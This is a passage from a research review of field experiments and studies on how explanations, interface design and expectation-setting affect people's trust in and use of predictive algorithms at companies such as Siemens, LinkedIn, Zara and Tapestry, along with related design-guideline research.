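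Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to help experts compare the AI's output with their own knowledge of the product. But when they repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points for factory workers. Comparing a marked spot with a reference picture evidently takes little expertise.

The radiologists' results are less favourable. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, well above the AI's 71.4%. The heatmaps reduced false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, compared with 68% for the other radiologists. But radiologists with heatmaps were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. According to the paper's discussion, explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong outputs,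 but this was true only in the factory.

The AI was wrong about 1 in 10 X-rays, compared with 1 in 40 circuit boards, so agreeing with it more often is riskier for radiologists. The radiologists' figure for wrong outputs fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, but it is based on only about five X-rays per person, so the drop could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that heatmaps can improve experienced workers' decisions in a single session. It does not show whether workers would still use the heatmaps a year later, or whether they would keep checking the rest of the board once they were used to the heatmaps. The boards in the experiment were also defective more often (14%) than those workers normally see. On a line where defects are rare, workers would have many more correct "faultless" scores to accept and more chances to stop paying attention.

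### LinkedIn: turning scores into sentences

LinkedIn's data scientists built a model with more than 100 input variables to predict which existing customers would buy more job slots, the spaces in which a company advertises its vacancies. For one customer, the model gave a likelihood of 0.85, and a standard explanation method added a list with entries such as "job_view_s4: 0.013". Salespeople could do little with such a list. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021), written by three LinkedIn employees, describes the program the company built to turn these lists into sentences.

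The program works as follows:

1. It calculates a score for each input variable for each customer, using Shapley values or a similar method.
2. It groups related input variables according to a file that staff write by hand. For example, last month's views and the previous month's views both belong to "views per job".
3. It puts the customer's numbers into a ready-made sentence for each group, such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."
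4. It gives each sentence the highest score among its input variables and ranks the sentences by these scores.
5. If several sentences cover much the same ground, it keeps only the one with the highest score, and then shows the salesperson the top few.

Yang and colleagues give an example with six input variables and three possible sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Scores of its input variables | Score of the sentence | Result |
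|---|---|---|---|
| Views per job | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | Shown first |
| Job slots purchased | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Shown second |
| Viewers per job | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | Dropped, because it overlaps with views per job |

The sentences are much easier to read than the list, but they leave out part of the explanation. A sentence about rising views describes what happened to the customer but not how it affected the prediction, so the salesperson has to assume that more views made a purchase more likely. The ranking can also understate a theme that several variables share. Three related variables with scores of 0.2 each produce a sentence with a score of 0.2, which ranks below a single-variable sentence with a score of 0.3, even though the three together contributed twice as much.

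Staff can also adjust what the program shows. They can hide a sentence if the change it reports is small, such as a rise in views of less than 10%, or lower the rank of variables that predict well but mean little to salespeople. They can add facts that the model never used, such as the website that a customer visited most. These choices are sensible for a sales tool but would be harder to defend in a credit decision, because the applicant is entitled to the real reasons for the decision.

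Some of the wording was also unclear. Salespeople could not tell whether one early sentence, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value", meant the countries where readers of the posts lived or the countries where the customer was hiring. The data scientists reviewed the sentences with salespeople and rewrote the unclear ones. In a survey, ten salespeople rated the alerts 3.5 out of 5 on average for helpfulness.

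LinkedIn also compared the new alerts with older ones and with no alerts at all.

| What LinkedIn measured | With the new alerts | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per alert shown, training products | 5.9% | 2.4% (older alerts) | below 0.001 |
| Clicks per alert shown, hiring products | 2.3% | 1.7% (older alerts) | 0.012 |
| Successful upsells, job slots | 17.0% | 14.0% (no alerts) | 0.084 |
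| Successful upsells, recruiting software | 9.6% | 5.9% (no alerts) | 0.214 |
| Average spending per account, job slots | $65,733 | $32,626 (no alerts) | 0.074 |
| Average spending per account, recruiting software | $25,863 | $2,908 (no alerts) | 0.071 |

The older alerts followed fixed rules. One typical rule recommended a customer if views per job had risen by more than 10% or job posts by more than 20% in the past month. The new alerts came from a model, so the higher click rates could reflect better recommendations, better explanations or both. Salespeople were not randomly assigned to the old or new alerts, and novelty may also have raised the click rates. Yang and colleagues tried to limit the novelty effect by counting clicks for three months, starting a month after launch.

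The click rate, which the paper calls an adoption rate, does not measure lasting use. Salespeople first saw the alert and the customer's likelihood of buying, and had to click to see the reasons. A click may show only that they wanted an explanation, not that they found it convincing.

To compare alerts with no alerts, LinkedIn randomly divided each salesperson's accounts into those with alerts and those without, and ran the test for three months. All four measures were better with alerts, but none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. Three were significant at 10%, the level used in the paper. The test for recruiting software took place when companies were freezing hiring because of COVID-19, so there were few sales to compare.

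There are other reasons for caution about these results. The upsell rate is the share of sales opportunities that succeeded, and salespeople decide which opportunities to open. Alerts can change that choice, so the opportunities in the two groups may differ even though LinkedIn assigned the accounts at random. The figures for spending on job slots are also inconsistent. With the standard errors in the paper ($4,703 and $4,500), the two averages would be about five standard errors apart, so the p-value should be far below the reported 0.074.

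### LinkedIn's larger trial

In *Unlocking Sales Growth*, Jena, Yang and Tan (2023) tested a later tool called Account Prioritizer. It predicts how much more or less each customer will spend at the next contract renewal and ranks customers with a score from −100 to 100. Salespeople, who may have 60 or more accounts, use the ranking to decide whom to contact. They can point at an icon beside the score to read the reasons, in sentences generated by the same program. As with Ericsson's on-request explanations, only people who want the reasons see them.

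In the trial, each salesperson saw scores and reasons for a random half of their accounts and nothing for the rest. The researchers balanced the halves by account size, region and customer type. After six months, with about 4,500 accounts in each group, renewal bookings as a share of target were 8.08% higher for accounts with scores. Jena and colleagues give no margin of error for this result, which covers only salespeople who looked at the scores at least once.

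The control accounts had no scores, so the trial measures the combined benefit of the prediction and the explanation. A third group of accounts with scores but no reasons would have separated the two. According to the paper, explanations increase trust and adoption, but the support for this comes mainly from a focus group. The salespeople in it said that scores alone were not enough, and they wanted to know the reasons and check them against what they knew about the customer. This is good evidence of what salespeople want, but the charts that Ahn and colleagues tested had little effect on people's use of a model.

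The 8.08% may also overstate what LinkedIn gained. Each salesperson divided their working hours between accounts with scores and accounts without them, so if the scores drew attention to some customers, the others got less. Suppose a salesperson wins an extra $5,000 from accounts with scores but loses $3,000 on the others as a result. The trial would show a gap of $8,000, while the company would be only $2,000 better off. The researchers chose this design for fairness, since giving scores to only some salespeople might have affected their pay. They told salespeople that accounts without scores could grow too, which may have reduced the problem.

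By the end, 85% of salespeople had looked at the scores at least once, which Jena and colleagues call adoption. They also compared 280 salespeople who went from occasional to regular use with 596 similar ones who did not. Regular use meant looking at the scores in at least 4 of 12 months. Renewal bookings relative to target were 20.4% higher for the regular users. The researchers matched the two groups by account size, region, time in the job and other factors, and found no significant difference between them in the preceding six months. But the salespeople chose how often to look. Someone who is becoming more ambitious, or whose customers are starting to grow, has more reason to open the tool and would probably also sell more without it.

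### Zara: a revenue figure that managers could interpret

At Zara, managers in each country cut prices week by week during end-of-season clearance sales. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Managers can overrule it. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Because managers earned more when revenue rose, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without further encouragement.

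Zara's managers often did not follow the tool's markdown recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, they followed 61.0% of them in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where another company ran the stores as a franchise. Managers commonly cut prices that the tool had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown that managers chose was 19.9%.

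Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to how managers set prices before the tool existed. Managers used to divide a product's stock by its weekly sales to see when it would run out. If 60 shirts remained and 10 sold each week, they would last six weeks, and a manager whose sale ended in four weeks would cut the price. Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. The new tool's screen still displayed the old stock figures prominently.

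Selling everything is not the same as earning the most. Suppose a store has 100 shirts that cost €30 in the regular season.

| Clearance price | Shirts sold | Share of stock sold | Revenue | Revenue as a share of regular value (€3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 80 | 80% | €1,600 | 53% |
| €15 | 100 | 100% | €1,500 | 50% |

A manager who looks at the share of stock sold would choose €15, while the tool would recommend €20. Managers' actual decisions fit this invented example. They were about 1 percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week that a product would take to sell out. With each additional price to set in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely.

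Zara then changed the screen twice. From the summer 2011 sale, it showed managers the revenue they had earned as a share of the stock's regular value (the last column of the table). This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool. From the summer 2012 sale, it also showed them the same figure for the same week and product group a year earlier, so a manager who saw 53 could compare it with last year's 50. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores.

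Adherence in Zara's own stores hardly changed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, managers in these stores had already begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen, and their adherence increased slightly. But in the statistical analysis, which allows for growing experience with the tool, adherence fell by about 2 points after the 2011 change and by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points after the 2012 change.

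Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once, so no managers went without them. The researchers compared franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores, but the latter got the changes too and had asked for them. If the changes also raised adherence among managers of Zara's own stores, the true effect on franchise managers would be larger than 9.5 points. If something else raised adherence in franchise countries in 2012, such as better training, the true effect would be smaller. The data begin with the winter 2010 sale, only one sale before the 2011 change. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the changes preliminary.

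The increase was uneven. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this convergence would have happened without any change to the screen, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. This effect cannot explain the rise in the average, though.

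The researchers considered whether the 2012 change worked simply by reminding managers that the tool existed. They rejected this because the 2011 change would have been an equally good reminder, yet it had no effect. By 2012, managers had already seen the revenue measure for a year, so Zara cannot know whether the measure and the benchmark would have worked as well if they had appeared together.

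The changes showed managers how well they were doing on the measure the tool was built to maximise, but gave no reasons for a recommended price. This information is closer to the feedback that Ahn and colleagues tested than to a chart of input variables. The changes may have shifted managers' attention from stock to revenue without changing their opinion of the algorithm, but the study did not measure trust.

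The adherence figures also can't show how many managers the tool persuaded. Revenue relative to the stock's regular value improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, which fits the pilot's result, but many other things changed at Zara in those years.

### Tapestry: the model that nobody could argue with

At Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared a simple model and an opaque model that recommended quantities to the allocators. The allocators were more likely to accept the opaque model's recommendations.

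Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two models that made recommendations to allocators. For half of the decisions, allocators got a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. This calculation is easy to follow. For example, if the latest week counts three times, the week before it twice and the earliest week once, then sales of 12, 6 and 6 units in those weeks give (36 + 12 + 6) / 6 = 9. For the other half, allocators got the output of a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information on promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

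To find out why allocators preferred the opaque model, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the decisions. The interviews suggested two reasons. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong, made up a story about the sales behind the number, and overruled the recommendation on that basis. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the causes better than they did. Allocators couldn't examine the opaque model in this way, but they were reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

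The stories led to worse results. According to Brown, when the two models performed about equally well, allocators who overruled the simple one caused more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue. The bakery experiment by Altintas and colleagues had a similar result, but Tapestry's evidence comes from people doing their real job.

It is less clear that the model's simplicity was responsible, because the models also used different data. The three-week average doesn't account for promotions, so an allocator who knows that last week's 12 sales came from one has good reason to send fewer than 9 units. The opaque model does account for promotions, so allocators have less to correct. DeStefano and colleagues describe the models' performance as similar, but allocators may still have thought that the model that used more information deserved more trust.

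Another difference is that colleagues helped to build only the opaque model. If they had helped to build the simple one too, allocators might have accepted more of its recommendations. The researchers credit the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model that allocators could not question. A company that bought an opaque model from outside would therefore have little reason to expect the same result.

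The study came out as a working paper in October 2022 and has apparently not appeared in a journal since. Georgetown University's page on its first author, Tim DeStefano, lists it only on SSRN, a website for working papers.

### Comparing the four cases

The cases seem to disagree, since more information helped at Siemens and did harm at Tapestry. But the companies changed different things.

| Company | What employees saw | Compared with | What else differed |
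|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | The AI's score with a heatmap | The same score without a heatmap, at random | Nothing by design |
| LinkedIn | Predictions with reasons in sentences | No predictions, at random | The prediction itself |
| Zara | Their own revenue results, later with a benchmark | Earlier sales, and managers who got the same changes | The year, and which managers had asked for the changes |
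| Tapestry | An opaque model's recommendations | A simple average's recommendations | The data, the method and colleagues' involvement |

Outputs were also easier to check in some tasks than in others. An inspector with a heatmap can look at the marked spot and see at once whether a component is missing. An allocator who doubts that a store needs nine handbags will find out weeks later, if at all. Allocators who knew the formula could therefore dispute its output but had no way to settle the dispute. The online experiments with apartment prices are consistent with this.

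The explanations also covered different things. A heatmap concerns one board, while Tapestry's allocators knew how the simple model worked in general. Even an employee who fully understands a method can't tell whether a particular output is wrong without knowing something about the case that the method ignores.

Zara and LinkedIn fit this pattern only loosely. Zara's franchise managers could not check a recommended price either, but they could see whether the season was going better than last year's. LinkedIn's salespeople could partly check a sentence about rising views against what they knew about the customer. Neither company measured whether people got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. LinkedIn counted clicks and sales, and Zara counted how often managers followed the tool. Higher figures on these measures are an improvement only if the recommendations are better than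 what employees would have done by themselves. Zara tested this in two countries before the rollout.

LinkedIn's employees evaluated LinkedIn's own tools. University researchers ran the other studies, but relied on the companies' data and cooperation. Companies are probably less willing to publish a trial where an explanation made no difference, so the published cases may make explanations look more useful than they usually are.

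### More recent field trials

Field trials that vary only the explanation are still rare. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal Management Science, summarises 39 papers on how people work with algorithms. Eight are field experiments, and only one of these varied whether people saw the algorithm's reasons.

That experiment, which Wang and others (not the team that built the credit models at QuickBooks) published in 2025, concerned loan applications. Human evaluators worked with an algorithm in four situations, which differed in how much information the decision required and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, so the gain did not require the rationale. The gain came from disagreements, and it was larger when evaluators overruled the algorithm because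 they had noticed contradictions in its output.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment with explanations based on input variables. People read the explanations as statements about causes and filled them in with their own beliefs. This led to confirmation bias, and the explanations affected people's confidence in the predictions unevenly. LinkedIn's sentences could have the same problem. A salesperson who already thinks that a customer is about to grow will easily find support in "views per job changed from 200 to 300", while a colleague who doubts it may dismiss the same increase as seasonal.

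Two trials with French job seekers, described in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), could separate the effect of explanations from that of predictions. Researchers emailed job recommendations to people registered with the public employment service in the Auvergne–Rhône–Alpes region; 18,947 people took part in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023. The researchers randomly varied both the algorithm that chose the jobs and the information shown with them, using two versions of the information in 2022 and four in 2023. Comparing people who got the same algorithm but different information isolates the effect of the information. The 2022 trial had no group without recommendations, so it cannot show whether recommendations help at all, which LinkedIn's trials examined.

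Other experiments in the special issue support parts of the researchers' explanations for the results at Zara and Tapestry. Liu and others found that ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go if it contradicted their own experience or what other drivers were doing. Peers mattered at Tapestry too, but its allocators knew that their peers had helped build the model, whereas the drivers watched what their peers did. In an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and others, giving managers feedback on their own performance raised the share who left the choice to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Zara's benchmark may have worked similarly, by giving managers a reason to doubt their old method.

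Ben-David and others studied an app that predicts when a customer's bank balance will fall below zero and sends a warning. Many customers did nothing, though they had no reason to distrust the app. Simpler warnings got more responses, and a longer explanation could well have led even fewer customers to respond.

Getting users to follow an algorithm more often is not always the right goal, even when the algorithm is good. At an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and others found that profits rose by 4.92% on average when employees could adjust the forecasts used by the inventory algorithm. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins or little sales history, where employees were more likely to know something missing from the data. Zara's managers still departed from about a third of the recommendations after both changes to the screen, and some of those departures may have been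 improvements.

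## How does the design of the interface affect trust and use?

In experiments, people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its output or know in advance that it will often be wrong, even though the model is no better. Most of these experiments lasted a single session and measured what participants said or chose, so they can't show whether people would still use the tool months later. Most of the evidence from real workplaces comes from project teams' own accounts.

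### Telling people what to expect

People have expectations of a feature before they first use it. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review of earlier studies, concludes that unmet expectations easily lead to distrust, frustration and disuse, especially among users who already have a poor opinion of AI.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways to set expectations. They built an imitation of an Outlook inbox in which an AI highlighted meeting requests. A click on a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. People in a pretest had expected such an assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers fixed its accuracy at 50% to make sure that it would disappoint. Before using it, participants saw one or more of these designs:

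- a gauge that gave the accuracy as 50%
- four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, including a likely mistake
- a slider between "fewer detections", with some requests missed, and "more detections", with some false alarms

The analysis of the first experiment covered 116 people, who saw the designs after a short demonstration and then answered questions. Those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be accurate about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. The gauge lowered expectations, but people who had just read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to do much better.

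Users seem to want accuracy figures early. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want explained, said that these figures helped them form realistic expectations, and some saw no need to repeat them at every use. Almost all understood an error rate, but many had difficulty with the margin of error around a predicted number. Accuracy is therefore harder to explain in a product that predicts prices than in one that sorts emails.

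Product teams are often reluctant to show a model's accuracy. Practitioners quoted in *Questioning the AI* (2020) worried that lay users would not know how to interpret it, and that accuracy on test data could differ from what users experience. The second worry is a good reason to measure accuracy in real use before publishing a figure. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites an experiment in which people reported more trust in systems that claimed high accuracy, but the effect weakened once they experienced lower accuracy.

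### Choosing which mistakes to make

Two features with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. In the second experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, the 325 participants included in the analysis each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right about exactly ten.

| | Version with more highlights | Version with fewer highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
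| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| Accuracy as participants judged it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance afterwards (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance is the average of five ratings, such as whether the person would use the assistant if it were available. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false highlights, as practitioners commonly assume. They think the result was the opposite because missed requests make more work for users than false highlights do. A reader can ignore a false highlight, but has to find a missed request and type in the meeting by hand.

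The table also shows that the first group's emails contained 7 meeting requests (5 + 2), while the second group's contained 13 (5 + 8). People with the second version therefore had more meetings to schedule, which may explain part of their lower opinion.

The three expectation designs helped only with the version that missed more requests. People who had seen one of them rated their acceptance of that version at 5.23, compared with 4.56 for people who had seen none. The slider had the clearest effect, though the groups were small. Acceptance fell by 0.81 points between the start and end of the task among the 23 people who saw no design, and by only 0.17 among the 18 who saw the slider. The designs limited disappointment but did not make people faster or more accurate at handling the emails. They made no significant difference with the other version, which people liked better.

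The best balance between false alarms and misses depends on the task. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people notice a bad film recommendation but may never notice that a recommender left out a good film. One practitioner in *Questioning the AI* said that doctors tolerate many false alarms because a missed tumour changes a patient's life.

Users of the same feature can also want different things from it. Some EMBERS users wanted nearly every forecast, while others wanted only a few reliable ones. In principle, a product can serve both groups with one model and two cut-offs, which takes much less work than building a second model.

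### Letting people adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* shows that people become more willing to use an algorithm when they have even a little control over it. In the first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's 20 forecasts or on their own.

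Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

The second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
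|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles had almost the same effect as letting them adjust by ten, even though a two-percentile change hardly matters when the model is off by 17.5 on average. People in the three groups that could adjust the model also made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them used the model, though they were no better at forecasting.

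The third experiment examined how people respond after using the model and seeing their results, which is when aversion usually sets in. Participants who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

A hotel pricing tool could apply this by letting managers move a recommended price by a few percent on the same screen where they accept it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made algorithmic forecasts worse, so allowing adjustments helps mainly when people would otherwise reject the algorithm altogether. A limit of 2% may also be far too narrow for employees who know something the model doesn't, like those who adjusted inventory forecasts at the car-parts chain.

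A feeling of control may have been enough in the email experiment too. Kocielnik and colleagues write that the assistant's behaviour depended on the version they had assigned, so moving the slider probably changed nothing. Daily users of a product would eventually notice that a control has no effect, so a company could not rely on such a control for long. Kocielnik and colleagues rejected deceptive descriptions for a similar reason, since continued use would reveal how well the system really worked.

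### Showing confidence and acting on it

The practitioners in *Questioning the AI* repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of AI that translates program code, is more favourable, citing two papers which argue that the scores can help people calibrate their trust. These positions are compatible because a score is useful to someone who will check an output marked 60% and skip one marked 95%, but only adds clutter for someone who has to check both.

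A product can also use the score itself to decide whether to act, suggest or stay silent. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, mention a method by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz that weighs the expected costs and benefits of acting against those of waiting for the user. A simplified version needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the output is right
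- a, the time saved if the product acts and is right
- c, the time lost if it acts and is wrong
- s, the time saved by a correct suggestion
- g, the time lost on a wrong suggestion

Acting is better than suggesting if

p × a − (1 − p) × c > p × s − (1 − p) × g

which is the same as

p > (c − g) / [(c − g) + (a − s)]

An email assistant could either add a meeting to the calendar without asking or suggest it to the user. In this invented example, a correct entry saves 2 minutes and a wrong one takes 10 minutes to fix, while a correct suggestion saves 1.5 minutes and a wrong one takes 0.1 minutes to ignore. Adding the meeting without asking then saves more time on average only if the assistant's confidence is above 9.9 / (9.9 + 0.5), or about 95%. If an undo button cuts the time needed to fix a wrong entry from 10 minutes to 1, this threshold falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Easy undo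 therefore lets a product act without asking in many more cases without wasting more of the user's time.

Suggestions need much less certainty. With the same figures, a suggestion is better than silence whenever p is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.5), or about 6%. This agrees with the preference for the assistant that highlighted more. Its mistakes would take up 3.8 minutes of a user's time (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.5), compared with 12.2 minutes for the other version (2 × 0.1 + 8 × 1.5).

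The calculation works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. It also assumes that the same person saves the time and deals with the errors. When a tool sends a bug report to the wrong team, the coordinator saves a minute but that team loses an hour. This is a reason to let the receiving teams set the threshold, as Ericsson did. Undo helps only if somebody notices the error, and if the assistant has already invited a customer to the wrong meeting, deleting the entry does not remove the embarrassment.

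### Making correction easy

Several of the 18 guidelines that Amershi and colleagues drew up for Microsoft concern what happens when a feature is wrong. Users should be able to dismiss an output, correct it, and call up the feature when it has failed to appear. One voice assistant met the guideline on correction by displaying a small "Tap to Edit" under each new reminder. Another guideline covers uncertain cases, and one phone keyboard follows it by offering three or four words instead of inserting one.

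In the hotel pricing software, entering one's own price took longer than accepting the recommended one because it required an extra screen. This makes a high acceptance rate harder to interpret, because users may have found the recommendations good or may only have wanted to avoid the extra screen.

Users who correct an output may also expect the feature to learn from the correction. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends telling people how and when their feedback will improve the product, and letting them opt out of giving any. If a team retrains its model every three months, an account manager who removes the same kind of customer from the list every Monday will see no change for weeks and may well conclude that the corrections are being ignored. The team could easily add a sentence on the screen about the next update.

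According to the same document, what counts as an error depends on what the user expects. A recommender that is useful 60% of the time can be a success for someone choosing a film and a failure for someone choosing a medicine.

### How Microsoft tested its guidelines

Amershi and colleagues grouped 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 35 ideas. They dropped those that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI, including "Build trust", which they found too vague to design for directly. Eleven team members then tried out the remaining 20 on 13 products, and after some were merged, split or deleted, 18 were left.

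For the main test, 49 people with experience in interface design and research looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, such as music recommenders, navigation apps and email filters. Most worked at one large software company. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses.

| Practitioners' judgement | Responses |
|---|---|
| The product applies the guideline | 313 |
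| The product violates it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply to this product | 106 |

The products often did poorly at explaining why they had done something, making clear how well they worked, and offering general settings for what the AI monitors and how it behaves. One participant could find no reason for a song recommendation, even on the song's own page. Some guidelines were hard to judge in one sitting, especially the one on adapting cautiously over time. The practitioners also rated how clear the wording was, and the team rewrote the guidelines that people confused with one another.

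This test shows that designers understand the guidelines and can find cases where they matter, but not that users are better off when a product follows them. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, examined that question in 18 surveys, one for each guideline, with 1,300 participants in total. Participants read descriptions of two fictional office products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. For some participants the products' AI worked well, and for others it worked less well. Two of the surveys failed because the descriptions did not differ noticeably.

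In the other 16, following a guideline affected ratings such as trust, feelings and perceived quality, although by different amounts. People who preferred the product that followed the guideline often mentioned control, reliability or productivity. Sometimes people preferred the product that violated it, mostly because of privacy, trust or personal taste. For example, one guideline recommends remembering recent activity, which is convenient but may also feel intrusive.

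In most of their surveys, Li and colleagues found no sign that the guidelines mattered more when the AI performed poorly. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, however, the designs helped only the version that people liked less. The results may differ because Kocielnik's participants had to deal with the missed requests themselves, while Li's participants only read about a weak product.

People's ratings of a described product may not reliably predict how they will work with a real one. Even people who have used a tool may not prefer the version that helps them most. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people annotated videos with or without AI recommendations. They performed better with the AI, and after the first part of the study they said it made the task easier. After trying both methods on similar videos, they preferred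 working by hand in several respects.

Microsoft has since added a workbook and a library of design examples to help teams apply the guidelines. Newer lists of guidelines also rest largely on expert opinion. For example, *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), which covers AI agents at work, ranks eight principles using a workshop survey and twelve interviews.

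Guidelines also come late in a project. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) examines how product teams use Google's People + AI Guidebook. Practitioners used it for design problems, teaching and communication between departments, but they wanted more help with the early choice of which problem to solve. That choice matters because good correction buttons can't make a feature useful if nobody needs its predictions.

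### Fitting the place of work

The diagnostic tool Brilliant Doctor did not suit the screens and other software in rural Chinese clinics. A feature can fail in this way before trust becomes an issue. A better model or a clearer explanation would not have fixed the mismatch. Spending a few days in one of the clinics would probably have revealed the problem.

The opposite happened with the Atlanta Fire Department's Firebird, according to Paleyes and colleagues. Its developers combined 12 data sets, including past fires, business licences and household data, and had to reconcile different spellings and formats of the same addresses. Fire inspectors did not need to see any of this. The team credits the interface for the inspectors' easy transition from pen and paper, but nobody compared it with another interface, so other things, such as the quality of the rankings or support from the department's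 management, may also have helped.

*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) compared three interfaces for a simulated system that predicts bacteraemia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. Forty-seven intensive-care doctors from five Israeli hospitals each saw three patient cases through one of the interfaces, chosen at random. All three interfaces contained the same charts of the patient's measurements over time.

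| Interface | Information beside the charts | What the doctor had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ten input variables that mattered most to the algorithm, which doctors do not usually use | Read |
| 2 | The current values that doctors normally use, with their healthy ranges | Read |
| 3 | The same values as in interface 2 | Type in the values first |

The rate at which doctors agreed with the system's prediction did not differ between the interfaces, but doctors who saw the algorithm's own input variables reported less trust than those who saw the familiar measurements (p = 0.05). Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar variables were confusing and may have reinforced the impression that the system was a black box. The students in Tang and Bosch's experiment likewise trusted models more when they recognised the input variables.

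Typing in the values did not raise trust, possibly because the doctors found it dull or redundant. Doctors who found the system more interactive trusted it more, but they gave both ratings in the same set of questionnaires, and a general liking for the system could explain the link.

The study has little power to detect differences in behaviour, because only 15 or 16 doctors used each interface and each made three decisions. The system's predictions were also correct in all three cases, so the study could not show whether an interface made doctors less likely to catch errors.

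### Consumer products

Consumers choose their own apps but often cannot independently check the predictions. Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026), in *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, interviewed 14 women in northern and central Europe who had used period-tracking apps such as Flo and Clue. These apps predict when a period will start, and many also predict moods and symptoms.

When a predicted mood did not match how they felt, most participants looked for the reason in themselves. One wondered whether she was in a depressive phase. Only two expressed doubts about the prediction. This is an unusual form of over-reliance, because only the user can know whether a prediction of her mood is right.

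A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. One participant compared the app to a horoscope and said that reading about her cycle could make her dread the following two weeks. Another avoided the predictive functions because she had felt something similar when she tracked her moods on paper. If a user feels worse because of a prediction and then records a bad mood, the prediction will look accurate in the app's data, and the company could not discover the effect from its own records.

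The apps gave users few ways to say that a prediction was wrong. One participant changed the dates of her past periods until the predicted moods fitted her own better. This may have made the app's period predictions worse, and the developers would have no way to tell her edits from honest corrections. A button for "I don't feel like this" would collect better data with less effort.

The apps also generally avoid the term "AI" on their screens and in their marketing. Participants mostly guessed correctly which functions used AI, but one had not known that her apps contained it. Surveys that ask people whether they use or trust AI will miss some of this use, because some people don't know that their apps contain AI.

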